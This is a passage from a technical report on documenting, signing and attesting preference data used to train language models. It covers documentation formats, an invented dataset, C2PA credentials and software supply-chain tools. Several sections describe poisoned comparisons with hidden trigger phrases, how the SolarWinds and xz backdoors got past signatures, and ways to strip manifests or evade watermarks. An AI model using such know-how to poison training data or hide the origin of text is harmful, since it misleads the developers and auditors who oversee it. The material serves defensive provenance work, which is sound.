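| Datasheets for Datasets | General | Yes | General | General | General | General |
| Data Statements (2018 form) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Croissant with its responsible-AI extension | General | No | Yes | Yes | General | Yes |
| Data Provenance Standards | No | No | No | No | General | No |
| SPDX 3.0 dataset profile | General | No | No | General | General | General |
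| CycloneDX | No | No | No | No | General | No |
| AI Alliance specification | Yes, optional | No | General | Yes, optional | Yes | General |
| NIST draft | Yes, recommended | No | No | Yes, recommended | Yes, recommended | General |

No format has a specific place for each of the six facts. A team could cover all six by completing CrowdWorkSheets and adding the NIST draft's field on synthetic data.

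Under the NIST draft, a team can leave every recommended field empty and still truthfully state that its documentation conforms. But anyone may write a "profile" that adds fields for a particular kind of data and makes some of them compulsory. A profile for preference data could require the pay, the demographics and the merging rule.

### A record for the invented dataset

A short record for the dataset of 200,000 comparisons might look like this:

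| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contents | 120,000 comparisons by a vendor's 400 annotators, 50,000 judgements by a model and 30,000 user votes |
| Instructions | Version 1 (favour complete answers) for 60,000 of the vendor's comparisons and version 2 (favour brief answers) for the other 60,000 |
| Pay | $1 per comparison |
| Demographics | 240 annotators in India and 160 in Kenya, aged 21 to 58; unknown for users |
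| Disagreement | Not measured |
| Model that wrote the answers | The developer's own model, version 3.1 |
| Merging rule | One judgement per pair, so no merging; each user vote counts four times in training |
| Cleaning | Duplicate prompts and personal information removed |

This is more documentation than most developers publish, but readers still can't calculate how often the annotators would have disagreed, because only one annotator judged each pair. Sending a tenth of the pairs to a second annotator would have cost another $12,000.

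The record also describes the annotators only as a group. Suppose annotators in India chose the more formal answer 70% of the time and those in Kenya 40% of the time. Across the whole dataset the formal answer wins 58% of the time, which looks like a mild preference shared by everyone. To find the difference, a reader would need each annotator's country beside each judgement. The reader also knows that two versions of the instructions existed but cannot sort the comparisons by version.

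The record omits some information because the developer doesn't have it. For example, it gives the vendor's count of human comparisons, but possibly neither company knows how many annotators consulted a chatbot. The format also has no place for some information, such as the developer's reason for counting each user vote four times.

Finally, this record has no hash or signature, so a reader cannot tell whether it describes the current version of the dataset.

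### Public datasets with good documentation

PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, avoids several of these problems. It contains conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the dataset includes each user's ratings along with demographic and cultural information about them. Kirk and colleagues linked the two through an anonymous participant number, so a reader can compare the preferences of different groups or follow one person's choices across conversations. The dataset keeps each rating separate, so a developer who wants a single label has to choose a rule for combining them and can test several.

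PRISM set out to study how preferences differ between people, which was a strong reason to keep this information. A company buying comparisons to improve a product may not have the same reason, and detailed personal data makes participants easier to identify.

A smaller dataset shows that documenting the rule for merging annotators' judgments takes little effort. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) prints the full guidelines given to its 16 annotators. At least three of them judged each pair of research reports. Ties were not allowed, and the majority choice became the label. Annotators could also state how confident they were, but the team used these answers only to send doubtful pairs back for another review. The guidelines name the qualities to consider but set no weights, because the team wanted to capture how people trade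 them off. The documentation gives this reason, so readers can tell that the omission was deliberate.

Some preference data have no annotators to describe. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses choices that communities had already made, such as votes, prizes and the removal of posts, instead of commissioning judgements. It includes a table that records, for each task, how the label arose and what supports each comparison. It also leaves a set of court rulings out of the benchmark because a ruling settles a dispute and doesn't express a preference. A similar table would suit the 30,000 user votes in the invented dataset, since most questions about instructions and pay do not apply to them.

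### How developers document data in practice

Many public datasets lack even basic documentation. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced the licences and sources of more than 1,800 fine-tuning text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of the datasets, and over half of the licences they did list were wrong.

A later audit by the same group, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. Dataset creators had evidently failed to pass on many of their sources' conditions.

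Both audits mainly covered licences and origins, and neither measured how well creators describe their annotators. A licence is usually a single line that the creator can copy from the source. If creators often get that wrong, their accounts of annotators' pay or disagreements are unlikely to be more accurate.

Merged datasets make such errors harder to trace. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a collection of 272,898 preference pairs from more than seven other datasets, including UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback is also the largest part of the collection in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, with 340,025 comparisons. A mistake in UltraFeedback could therefore reach models trained on either collection. To address this, the AI Alliance's specification requires a new card and identifier for every derived dataset, with references to all the datasets it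 came from. However, if a source's card omits a fact, that fact stays missing in everything built on the source.

Models are often no better documented than datasets. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face and found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent of a dataset card. The 32,111 figure is the number of pages, not the number of models they checked. The percentage also counts every model equally, whether it is an obscure experiment or has millions of users.

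Popular datasets have much more complete documentation than unused ones. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. A filled-in section can still contain very little information. The comparison also doesn't show whether popularity encourages creators to write more or good documentation attracts users.

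Studies of public cards don't cover the feedback data that leading developers keep private. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, where average marks for training data are low, is better evidence about these companies. Overall scores in December 2025 ranged from 95 out of 100 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may value such records more than consumers do.

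Developers clearly have enough documentation formats to choose from, so something else is limiting adoption. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026) reviewed 59 academic contributions on dataset documentation tools to find out what that might be. The tools' creators often gave transparency and accountability as their aims. These mostly benefit outsiders, while the developer does the work, so a team with a deadline has little reason to fill in another form unless a customer or regulator requires it.

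### Orr's objection

Better compliance might still not produce the information people want. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that documentation turns an improvised process into a tidy story. Teams try something, find that it doesn't work and change course, but the finished document presents a series of sensible steps. Readers learn what is in the dataset but very little about why. Orr is mainly concerned about accountability, because if the document leaves out the alternatives, outsiders can't see that the team had a choice and so have nothing to contest. More detailed disclosure of the same kind would not help.

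Some evidence supports this argument. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed dataset creators and found the work much messier than published descriptions suggest. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare data transparency rules to nutrition labels and conclude that the current rules often fall short of their aims.

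In the invented case, a document written at the end of the project might state that annotators "judged overall quality under detailed guidelines". This would be true, but it would omit that the developer reversed its instructions on length halfway through, after someone noticed that the model's answers were getting too long. It would also omit the team's decision to keep rather than discard the first 60,000 comparisons, which had cost $60,000, so an outsider would not know there was a decision to challenge.

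Amironesei and Dunietz advise teams to document their work continuously, starting with the planned sources and methods and revising the account as plans change. They also suggest keeping partial internal documents from particular milestones. If the hypothetical developer had done this, its files would include the original instructions, a dated note about the long answers, and the revised instructions. Anyone comparing the three could see that the plan had changed, even if the final document made the process look seamless.

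Orr's criticism also applies less to some formats than to others. Bender and Friedman's data statements include a section on why the texts were chosen, and CrowdWorkSheets includes a question about how the team decided to word its instructions. A team that answers such questions months later may still give a neater reason than the real one, so the date of the answer matters.

Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that continuous documentation takes more resources and complicates the work. They also observe that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. This could make people more careful about their decisions, or about what they put in writing. A note such as "legal asked us to drop these prompts" is useful to an auditor, but an employee might prefer to say it in a meeting.

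Most of these notes would also stay inside the company. The NIST draft advises organisations to omit proprietary information from public documents, and Amironesei and Dunietz expect internal records to be more thorough. The public might therefore still get the tidy version, but an auditor with access to the internal files could compare it with the notes made at the time.

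## Recording and signing each judgement when it is made

The invented dataset's documentation shows that annotators worked under two versions of the instructions, but not which version applied to each comparison. A labelling platform, the website or program in which annotators work, can record the version each time an annotator makes a judgement. It can also sign the record before anyone filters or exports the data, so that later changes are detectable.

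### What the platform should capture

Suppose that annotator 217 judges comparison 84,112 on 9 March 2026. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and both answers | Full text, with a hash of each | Whether the training file contains the text that the annotator read |
| Model that wrote the answers | Version 3.1, its standing instructions and its settings | Whether that model has traits that the comparison could pass on |
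| Instructions | Version 2, with a hash of the document | Which comparisons followed the request for brief answers |
| Annotator | 217 | What else the same person judged |
| Screen order | B on the left, A on the right | Whether the annotator favours one side of the screen |
| Choice | A | Whether a later script swapped the labels |
| Time | Opened at 10:14:05, clicked at 10:18:02 | Whether the annotator had time to read both answers |
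| Corrections | None | Who changed the label, when and why |

The vendor and the developer must agree on how to store text for the hashes to match. Some systems store "é" as one character and others as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look the same on screen but have different hashes, so a careless conversion could make thousands of genuine records look altered.

A hash of the weights file would identify the exact version of the model. A product name isn't enough, because it can stay the same when the model changes, as GPT-4o's did in the sycophantic update of April 2025.

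Screen order is easy to leave out of the record because it is unrelated to the quality of the answers. If the platform places the answers at random, a careful annotator should choose the left-hand one about half the time. Over 300 comparisons, that is 150 choices, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8.7. If annotator 217 chose the left-hand answer 180 times, the excess would be about 3.5 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an imbalance that large, in either direction, for roughly one careful annotator in 1,500.

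*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) gives a broader reason to keep such details, arguing that some annotators' responses are not preferences at all. A person may have no real opinion, form one on the spot, or react to the way the platform presents the question. Genuine preferences should stay stable when the same question is repeated under equivalent conditions. A platform can test this by repeating pairs if it keeps the annotator's number, the screen order and a link between the two judgements.

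A correction should be a new record that refers to the old one. If a reviewer changes a choice from A to B, the file should contain both choices, the reviewer's number and the reason. If the platform overwrites the original, an auditor can't distinguish a corrected mistake from an altered judgement.

### One comparison in the PROV model

Companies that keep these details under different names can't easily combine their records. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a general vocabulary for describing where things came from. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

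In slightly simplified PROV notation, comparison 84,112 looks like this:

| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `entity(comparison-84112)` | The finished record, including the choice |
| `activity(judgement-84112, 10:14:05, 10:18:02)` | The four minutes of reading and choosing |
| `agent(annotator-217)` | The person who chose |
| `used(judgement-84112, answer-A)` | The annotator read answer A, with similar lines for answer B and the prompt |
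| `wasGeneratedBy(comparison-84112, judgement-84112)` | The judgement produced the record |
| `wasAssociatedWith(judgement-84112, annotator-217, instructions-v2)` | Annotator 217 made the judgement under version 2 of the instructions |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(annotator-217, vendor)` | The annotator worked for the vendor |
| `wasAttributedTo(answer-A, model-3.1)` | Version 3.1 of the model wrote answer A |

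AI feedback fits the same structure. The judging model replaces the annotator as the agent, and its written principles replace the instructions. Filtering is another activity, which uses one file and produces a smaller one. An auditor can therefore follow a comparison through the whole feedback pipeline with one kind of query.

PROV can also help find inconsistent records. Its companion documents include a set of validity constraints, according to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains metadata standards. These constraints forbid using an entity before it exists, so software could flag a judgement dated earlier than the answers it compares. But PROV has no signatures of its own, and a vendor can write eight consistent statements about an annotator who does not exist.

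### OWASP's requirements for labelling

OWASP, a non-profit known for its software security guidance, has turned some of this advice into requirements that an assessor can test. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for critical uses such as infrastructure. OWASP recommends aiming for at least Level 2 in most production systems.

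Four requirements in the chapter on training data concern labelling. At Level 1, the platform must control access and log all labelling activity. At Level 2, the company must hash or sign its labels, make the logs tamper-evident, and redact, anonymise or encrypt sensitive information in the labels.

The project merged a change into version 1.0 that extends two of these requirements to preference data. The Level 1 requirement now includes keeping annotators' identities with the dataset, so that an assessor can trace every preference pair to a specific, verified person throughout the training pipeline. A vendor that deletes annotators' ID numbers when it exports a file would fail this requirement even if its own platform kept them. The requirement on hashes and signatures now explicitly covers preference pairs too.

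Allowing either a hash or a signature leaves a weakness, because anyone who can alter a file of comparisons can usually replace a hash stored beside it. The hash protects the file only if someone else holds a copy of the hash, whereas replacing a signature also requires the vendor's private key. These four requirements also omit the model that wrote the answers and the version of the instructions, so a company could meet all four and still be unable to explain why its model is sycophantic.

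User votes need separate treatment because they do not come from a labelling platform. OWASP's *Development-time threats* notes that training data usually exist only during development, but that when a model is trained continuously on user data, some of the training data are in the live system and need protection there too. The chat product itself would have to record the invented developer's 30,000 votes, and most of the voters have no verified identity.

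### How content credentials work

OWASP leaves companies to choose a format for their signed records. One candidate is content credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits, in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA (2026) calls the signed record a manifest in version 2.3 of its technical specification and uses a photograph as an example.

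The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the photograph, such as the camera's make or the location. It then lists them in a claim, along with a hash of each, and signs the claim. If an assertion is changed, it no longer matches its hash, and changing the claim makes the signature invalid.

One of the assertions, called a hard binding, ties the manifest to the photograph with a hash of some or all of the file, so nobody can move the manifest to another picture without detection. A manifest can also have soft bindings, such as an invisible watermark, which help people match a photograph to its manifest after someone has resized the picture or removed the metadata.

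When an editor combines two photographs, the editing software lists both as ingredients of the new picture and can include their manifests. Readers can then trace the picture back through its earlier versions. In its implementation guidance, C2PA requires every standard manifest to state whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. If the software created new content, the manifest must also name the type of source, such as a camera or a generative model.

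Software that checks a manifest must determine whether to trust the signer. The signer's public key comes with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities that may issue certificates to signing hardware and software, and a company can add its own list. A trusted timestamp shows that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid, so others can check it years later.

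C2PA divides the assertions in a manifest into "created" ones, which it attributes to the signer, and "gathered" ones, which it does not. If a vendor put the annotators' choices among the gathered assertions, its signature would protect them from alteration without making them the vendor's own statements. An auditor should check whether the vendor listed the choices as created or gathered.

### What the specification covers beyond media

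C2PA's older guidance suggested keeping manifests for text in a separate repository because text files had no standard place for them. Version 2.3 added a way to embed a manifest in plain text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers three methods from version 2.4. One appends invisible characters to the text, another puts a visible block in a comment or at the top of the file, and the third adds an element to a web page.

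C2PA has a binding that covers a collection of files, and its example is a folder of training data for a model. Its source types include one for data that a trained model produced, which would suit AI feedback. Another assertion can identify a file as a dataset or a model. In principle, a developer could sign a model and list its feedback dataset as an ingredient, but this would only be the developer's statement that it used the data.

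C2PA has no standard assertion for a preference comparison, but it lets companies define their own under their domain names, so a vendor could create one called `com.vendor.judgement`. Ordinary checking software could confirm that nobody had altered the assertion but could not interpret its fields. The companies that exchange the data would have to agree separately on what the fields mean.

### Signing comparison 84,112

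The invented vendor could sign annotator 217's judgement as follows:

1. The annotator clicks on answer A. The platform saves the prompt, both answers and the choice in a small file.
2. The platform writes an assertion that it created the file at 10:18:02. It must also choose a source type, which is awkward because a model wrote most of the text and a person made the choice.
3. It puts the choice, the screen order and the version of the instructions in a `com.vendor.judgement` assertion. The annotator's number goes in a separate assertion, so that the vendor can later remove it without losing the rest.
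4. It lists the two answers as ingredients. If the developer signed them when its model wrote them, their manifests show which version was responsible.
5. It hashes the file and records the hash as the hard binding.
6. It lists all the assertions in a claim, signs the claim with the vendor's key and obtains a trusted timestamp.
7. On delivery, the developer checks the hash, the signature, the certificate and the timestamp.

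If an export script later swaps the labels in the file, the hash will no longer match. If a reviewer changes the choice to B, the platform signs a new file and lists the old one as an ingredient, so both versions remain available.

The vendor's platform, rather than the annotator, signs the record. In version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA stopped using the term "actor" for people and organisations and removed identified people from the metadata about assertions. Its default trust list is for hardware and software. The signature can therefore establish that a particular platform recorded a click from account 217, but not who made the click.

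### How well the format fits feedback data

C2PA designed the format for media. Its *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) gives realistic images, synthetic audio and convincing video as the reason for the work. A developer whose annotators compare pictures could use the format almost unchanged, because the picture files may already have credentials attached, but the format is less suited to text comparisons.

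Size is one problem. The method for plain text turns each byte of the manifest into one of 256 invisible characters, most of which take up four bytes. A 10-kilobyte manifest adds about 10,000 characters, or nearly 40 kilobytes, to a comparison that may itself be only 4 kilobytes. The developer would also have to remove the invisible characters before training, or the model would learn from them.

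Embedded manifests are easy to strip. Encypher's library has a function that returns the manifest and the clean text separately, which is useful for honest developers but also for anyone who wants to hide a text's origin. A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence of anything, especially since most text never had one. For feedback data, it is more practical to store the manifests separately and refer to them by the comparison's number.

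If the annotators complete 4,000 comparisons a day for 30 working days, a separate 10-kilobyte signed manifest for each comparison would take up 1.2 gigabytes in total. The vendor could instead have the platform put each day's records in a Merkle tree and sign only the root. The platform then makes 30 signatures instead of 120,000, and the proof for one comparison needs 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. However, someone with access to the platform could alter a record between the click and the end of the day. Signing every hour would shorten that period with little extra work.

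A batch signature protects the records just as well as content credentials do. C2PA's format adds shared rules for certificates, ingredients and removals, which matter most when data pass through several companies. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reuses C2PA's techniques for entire machine-learning pipelines.

C2PA (2025) states that content credentials show whether provenance data are well formed and free from tampering, not whether they are true. A signature on a false label therefore stays valid even after people learn that the annotator cheated. The vendor can add a correction, but it can't, and shouldn't be able to, invalidate the original signature.

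### Using marks on AI-written text to check annotators

Some laws now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. A vendor could look for these marks in work that a person was supposed to write.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing, so text may carry no mark if an annotator used such a system to correct the grammar.

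California's law is less useful here because its marking duty does not cover text. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes how SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026, amended the state's AI Transparency Act (originally SB 942). The Act previously covered only generative systems with more than a million users, but now applies to any that are publicly accessible in the state. Providers must mark images, video and audio with a hidden record of the provider, system and date, and must offer a free tool to read it. This could help a vendor that pays people to record speech or take photographs.

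Text is hard to mark because it has little room for hidden information. Invisible characters disappear if an annotator retypes the answer or the platform cleans up pasted text. A statistical watermark is more durable because it is in the choice of words. At each step, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model favours one. A detector with the key counts how many words come from the favoured half.

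Suppose marked text uses favoured words 65% of the time and human writing does so 50% of the time. In a 200-word answer, the detector would count about 130 favoured words, where it would expect 100 from a person. The standard deviation for human writing is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7, so fewer than one honest answer in 50,000 would score that high. In a 20-word answer, the detector would count about 13 where it would expect 10. About 13% of honest answers would score at least that high, so a vendor that rejected short answers on this basis would accuse many innocent people.

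Rewording or translating the text weakens the watermark. An annotator can also run an openly available model with watermarking switched off. Each provider has its own key, so the vendor would need access to a detector for every chatbot its annotators might use.

The vendor must also apply the test to the right text. If a model that marks its output wrote the two answers in a comparison, both should contain the mark. An answer that the annotator rewrote may still contain part of the original mark, so the test gives a clear result only on demonstrations and other text written from scratch. The laws don't help an auditor check the vendor's 120,000 comparisons, because those are only clicks.

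### Identifying annotators and protecting their privacy

An annotator's ID number helps an auditor trace poisoned comparisons, but a complete record of an annotator's choices, hours and working speed also reveals a lot about that person. Governments recommend both traceability and privacy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), for instance, recommends using authentic data, and minimising and anonymising it, at the same stage of development.

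Pseudonyms are the usual compromise. The vendor gives each annotator a random number, keeps the list of names in a separate system and sends only the numbers to the developer. Each annotator's number should stay the same throughout a dataset, so that the developer can group that person's work, but differ between customers, so that two developers can't combine their files to learn more about the same person.

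A hash of the annotator's email address would be a poor pseudonym, because anyone with a list of likely addresses could hash each one and look for a match. With 400 annotators, this would take a fraction of a second. Even a random number offers limited protection if the file also contains an annotator's country, age and working hours. Under EU data protection law, the number is still personal data for a company that can link it to a person.

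The vendor also has to justify keeping each detail. CNIL, France's data protection authority, advises developers in *Annotating data* to keep only annotations that are relevant to what the system does, meaning those with a proven or plausible link to the model's performance. That advice concerns labels rather than annotators. A company that applied the same test to annotators' records would probably keep their language and expertise but struggle to justify keeping their keystrokes, which are mainly useful for detecting cheating. It would need to explain that purpose separately and set a date for deleting the keystrokes.

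Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about a person, could replace some of this information. For example, a nursing board could sign a statement that someone is a registered nurse. The holder keeps the credential and can use it to prove the qualification. The vendor could then record that a registered nurse judged the question about the feverish baby, and an auditor could check the board's signature, in some systems without learning the nurse's name.

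C2PA supported verifiable credentials until version 2.0, which removed them along with other references to identified people. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the format, provides another way for someone to prove control of a digital identity and document their role in making a file. It is intended for people who want to be named, such as a photographer seeking credit, but most annotators have little to gain from attaching their names to 300 comparisons. A credential can also be lent or sold, so a signature made with the nurse's credential is better evidence than an account number but does not prove that the nurse made the judgement.

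Erasure is harder to reconcile with logs that nobody can alter. EU law lets people demand that a company erase their personal data in some circumstances, for example when it no longer needs the data for the original purpose. The company can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data. These rules can protect annotators in India and Kenya if the company that holds their data is established in the EU, and both countries also have their own data protection laws.

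The vendor should therefore enter only hashes in the log, not names or annotators' numbers. Before hashing a record, it should add a salt, a string of random characters that it stores with the record. Without a salt, someone could identify annotator 217's entry by trying all 400 numbers. A salt of 16 random bytes creates 2¹²⁸ possibilities for each number, far too many to try. If the annotator later demands erasure, the vendor deletes the record and its salt. The hash stays in the log, but nobody can link it to a person unless another copy of the record or salt survives. The proofs for the other comparisons still work because the only part of the deleted record they need is its hash.

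C2PA's format allows something similar. A company can redact an assertion when it uses the file as an ingredient in a new file, if the new claim lists what the company removed. A reader can then see that the manifest once included an annotator's number but not what the number was. The vendor should delete the whole assertion, because the salt may remain if it keeps the empty container, which C2PA also allows. Companies may not redact the assertion that describes how the file was made, so the annotator's number should never go there.

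Erasure still limits what an auditor can investigate. Once the vendor deletes the link between annotator 217 and the 300 comparisons, nobody can tell which comparisons came from the same annotator if a secret phrase later turns up in ten of them. The vendor could reduce this risk by checking for suspicious patterns before deleting anything and keeping a signed summary of the results. The summary would cover only what the vendor thought to check, and an auditor with a new question could not go back to the deleted links.

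## Attesting each processing step, and what software supply chains teach

A vendor's signature on annotator 217's judgement lets the developer detect later changes to that record. But the developer then filters the comparisons, combines them with other data, sets their weights and trains two models, and a fault at any of these steps can affect the finished model.

Software companies have a similar problem, because code passes through many people and machines before a customer installs it. Over the past decade they have developed standards for signing each step, and most of the systems proposed for machine learning build on those standards.

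### How software teams sign their work

The in-toto framework (2023) lets a customer check who carried out each step and in what order. The project owner signs a layout, which lists the steps and the public keys authorized for each one. The person or script that carries out a step signs a record called a link, which contains hashes of the step's input files (materials) and output files (products).

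In the specification's example, Alice owns a project, Diana writes a script and Bob packages it for a customer, Carl. Carl's installer checks that Alice signed the layout and that Diana and Bob signed their links. It also checks that the script Diana produced has the same hash as the script Bob used. Finally, it opens the package and compares the script inside with Diana's, so Bob can't change the script without Carl noticing. A layout can also set a threshold, for example by requiring two machines to build the same program and sign matching results.

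These checks depend on the project owner and the people doing the work being honest. In-toto does not protect against someone who follows every step but introduces a fault along the way. It also accepts a careless layout, such as one without code review.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a company protects parts of this process. One set of levels covers source code, and another covers the build, in which a machine turns source code into a finished program. The table follows the build levels in SLSA's *Build* guidance. The table's last column adapts them to filtering feedback data, which SLSA does not cover.

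| Level | Requirement for software | Protection | Equivalent for filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | The developer keeps no record |
| 1 | A record of how the platform built the package | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge | A script notes the input file, the filter's version and the output file |
| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | The data platform signs the record, so the engineer who ran the filter doesn't have to |
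| 3 | A hardened platform keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key away from them | Tampering during the build | The filter's code cannot reach the signing key or another team's run |

Companies must protect their signing keys from theft, and Sigstore's *Overview* describes a way to sign files without keeping such keys. The signer's software creates a new key pair for each signature, and the signer logs in with an existing account, such as an email account. A certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate linking the public key to that account. The software discards the private key after signing, and a public transparency log called Rekor stores the file's hash, the signature and the certificate.

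Anyone who downloads the file can check the signature, the certificate and the log entry. They also need to check that the certificate names the account they expected, since an attacker can obtain a valid certificate for their own account. Someone who takes over the real account can still sign, but its owner can watch the log for signatures they did not make.

A bill of materials lists what a product contains, whereas in-toto and SLSA record the steps that produced it. If researchers find a flaw in a component, a company can search its bills of materials for every product that includes that component. However, a signature on the list does not reveal whether its author left out a component.

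*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a general design for logging signed statements about any product. A company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against its own rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the design as a proposed standard in June 2026, and Microsoft documents a service that issues such receipts.

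SCITT would suit private feedback data because the statements can be encrypted and the service does not need to read them. A developer could register its filtering rules in March without publishing them, then show them to an auditor in September. The receipt would prove that the developer had not changed the rules since March. The vendor, the developer and the auditor could also register separate statements about the same file.

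The developer could still register a false statement. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency holds dishonest parties accountable but does not stop them. A dishonest service could also show different versions of its log to different people, so auditors need to compare the versions they receive. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) also notes that a log does not guarantee that every real event was recorded.

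### SolarWinds and xz

Two well-known attacks got past signatures in different ways. In the first, attackers broke into SolarWinds, whose Orion software many US government agencies used to manage their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2021), they tested their method on an update in October 2019 and were inserting a backdoor into Orion by February 2020. SolarWinds then signed the software and sent it to customers.

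The attackers had placed malware on the machine that built Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that the malware waited for a build to start, then replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor. It also included safeguards to keep the build from failing, since a failure might have alerted the developers. SolarWinds estimated that as many as 18,000 customers received the compromised updates, according to SecurityWeek, although the attackers seem to have been interested in only a few hundred of them.

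The customers' signature checks passed because SolarWinds had signed the files after the attackers changed them. The checks would have exposed a change made to the update on its way to customers. If a second machine had built Orion from clean source code, its output would have differed from the compromised build. An in-toto threshold could then have blocked the release, unless the attackers had also reached the second machine.

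The attack on xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, came from a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had become one of the project's maintainers. The original maintainer, who goes by Larhzu, states that Jia Tan created and signed the release files for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor. The signatures were genuine, and Jia Tan had permission to make them.

Being trusted also helped Jia Tan get around other checks. OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service, accepted Jia Tan's request to switch off a feature when testing xz, and the backdoor later relied on that feature. A bot had marked the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact with a history of contributions.

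An engineer discovered the backdoor while investigating logins that used too much computing power. His announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reported that one part of it was in the release files but not in the public source code. Comparing the two would have revealed that part. But a maintainer with Jia Tan's access could probably have put everything in the public code, and the comparison would then have found nothing.

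For feedback data, the equivalent of the SolarWinds attack is someone altering comparisons on the developer's filtering server just before it signs the output. Running the filter again on another machine would expose the change. The equivalent of xz is a vendor's employee signing a batch that they know contains poisoned comparisons. Checking signatures or hashes would not catch this, but the signatures would still help with the clean-up. The vendor could identify every batch the employee had signed, just as Larhzu could tell users that Jia Tan had made every release with Jia Tan's signature.

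### Effect and adoption

In-toto's designers tested it on paper against 30 attacks on software supply chains that took place between January 2010 and January 2019. In 23 attacks, the attackers had no signing key, and in-toto would have exposed the tampering. It would also have exposed two of the other seven, but the results for the last five depended on how a company had set up its checks. The designers also looked at three real deployments. One would have stopped all 30 attacks, another 27, and the third, which did not require several parties to sign the same step, 25.

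The designers made this assessment themselves and knew how each attack had worked, so the figures are probably optimistic. But the checks were quick, adding less than 0.6 seconds to an installation at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software.

Getting attestation adopted is harder than building the technology. SecurityBrief reported that in-toto, which began as an academic project, has graduated from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's programme for open-source software. The package registries npm and PyPI, from which programmers download JavaScript and Python code, introduced attestations based on Sigstore in 2023 and 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). But *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had attestations in four large registries, including npm and PyPI.

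*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reports higher figures for npm, with signed provenance on 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of a random sample. The two studies probably chose their packages differently, but both show that most ordinary packages have no attestation. Of 188 packages that had ever carried an attestation, 19 later published a stable release without one, and their users couldn't easily tell whether the maintainer had forgotten to sign or an attacker had taken over.

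Checking the signer's identity can also produce so many warnings that people tend to ignore them. Many projects sign each version from its own release label, so the identity in the certificate changes every time. Requiring an exact match would have raised alerts for 67.1% of the npm packages in the study and 83.7% of those on PyPI. Accepting any release label reduced these figures to 48.1% and 14.0%.

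A developer that buys feedback data can require signatures more easily than a registry with millions of volunteer contributors, because the developer deals with only a few vendors and can make signed deliveries a condition of the contract. It also needs signatures more. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that signing is most useful when files leave a registry, for instance when someone copies them to another site, because the registry's own security no longer protects them. Purchased feedback data usually goes directly from vendor to developer, without that protection at any point.

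### A chain for the invented dataset

A developer could use in-toto's model for the dataset of 200,000 comparisons. Suppose that the chat product originally recorded 36,000 votes and the filter removed 6,000 of them because they contained duplicate prompts or personal information. The chain would have five attested steps:

| Step | Materials | Products | What else the attestation names | Who signs |
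|---|---|---|---|---|
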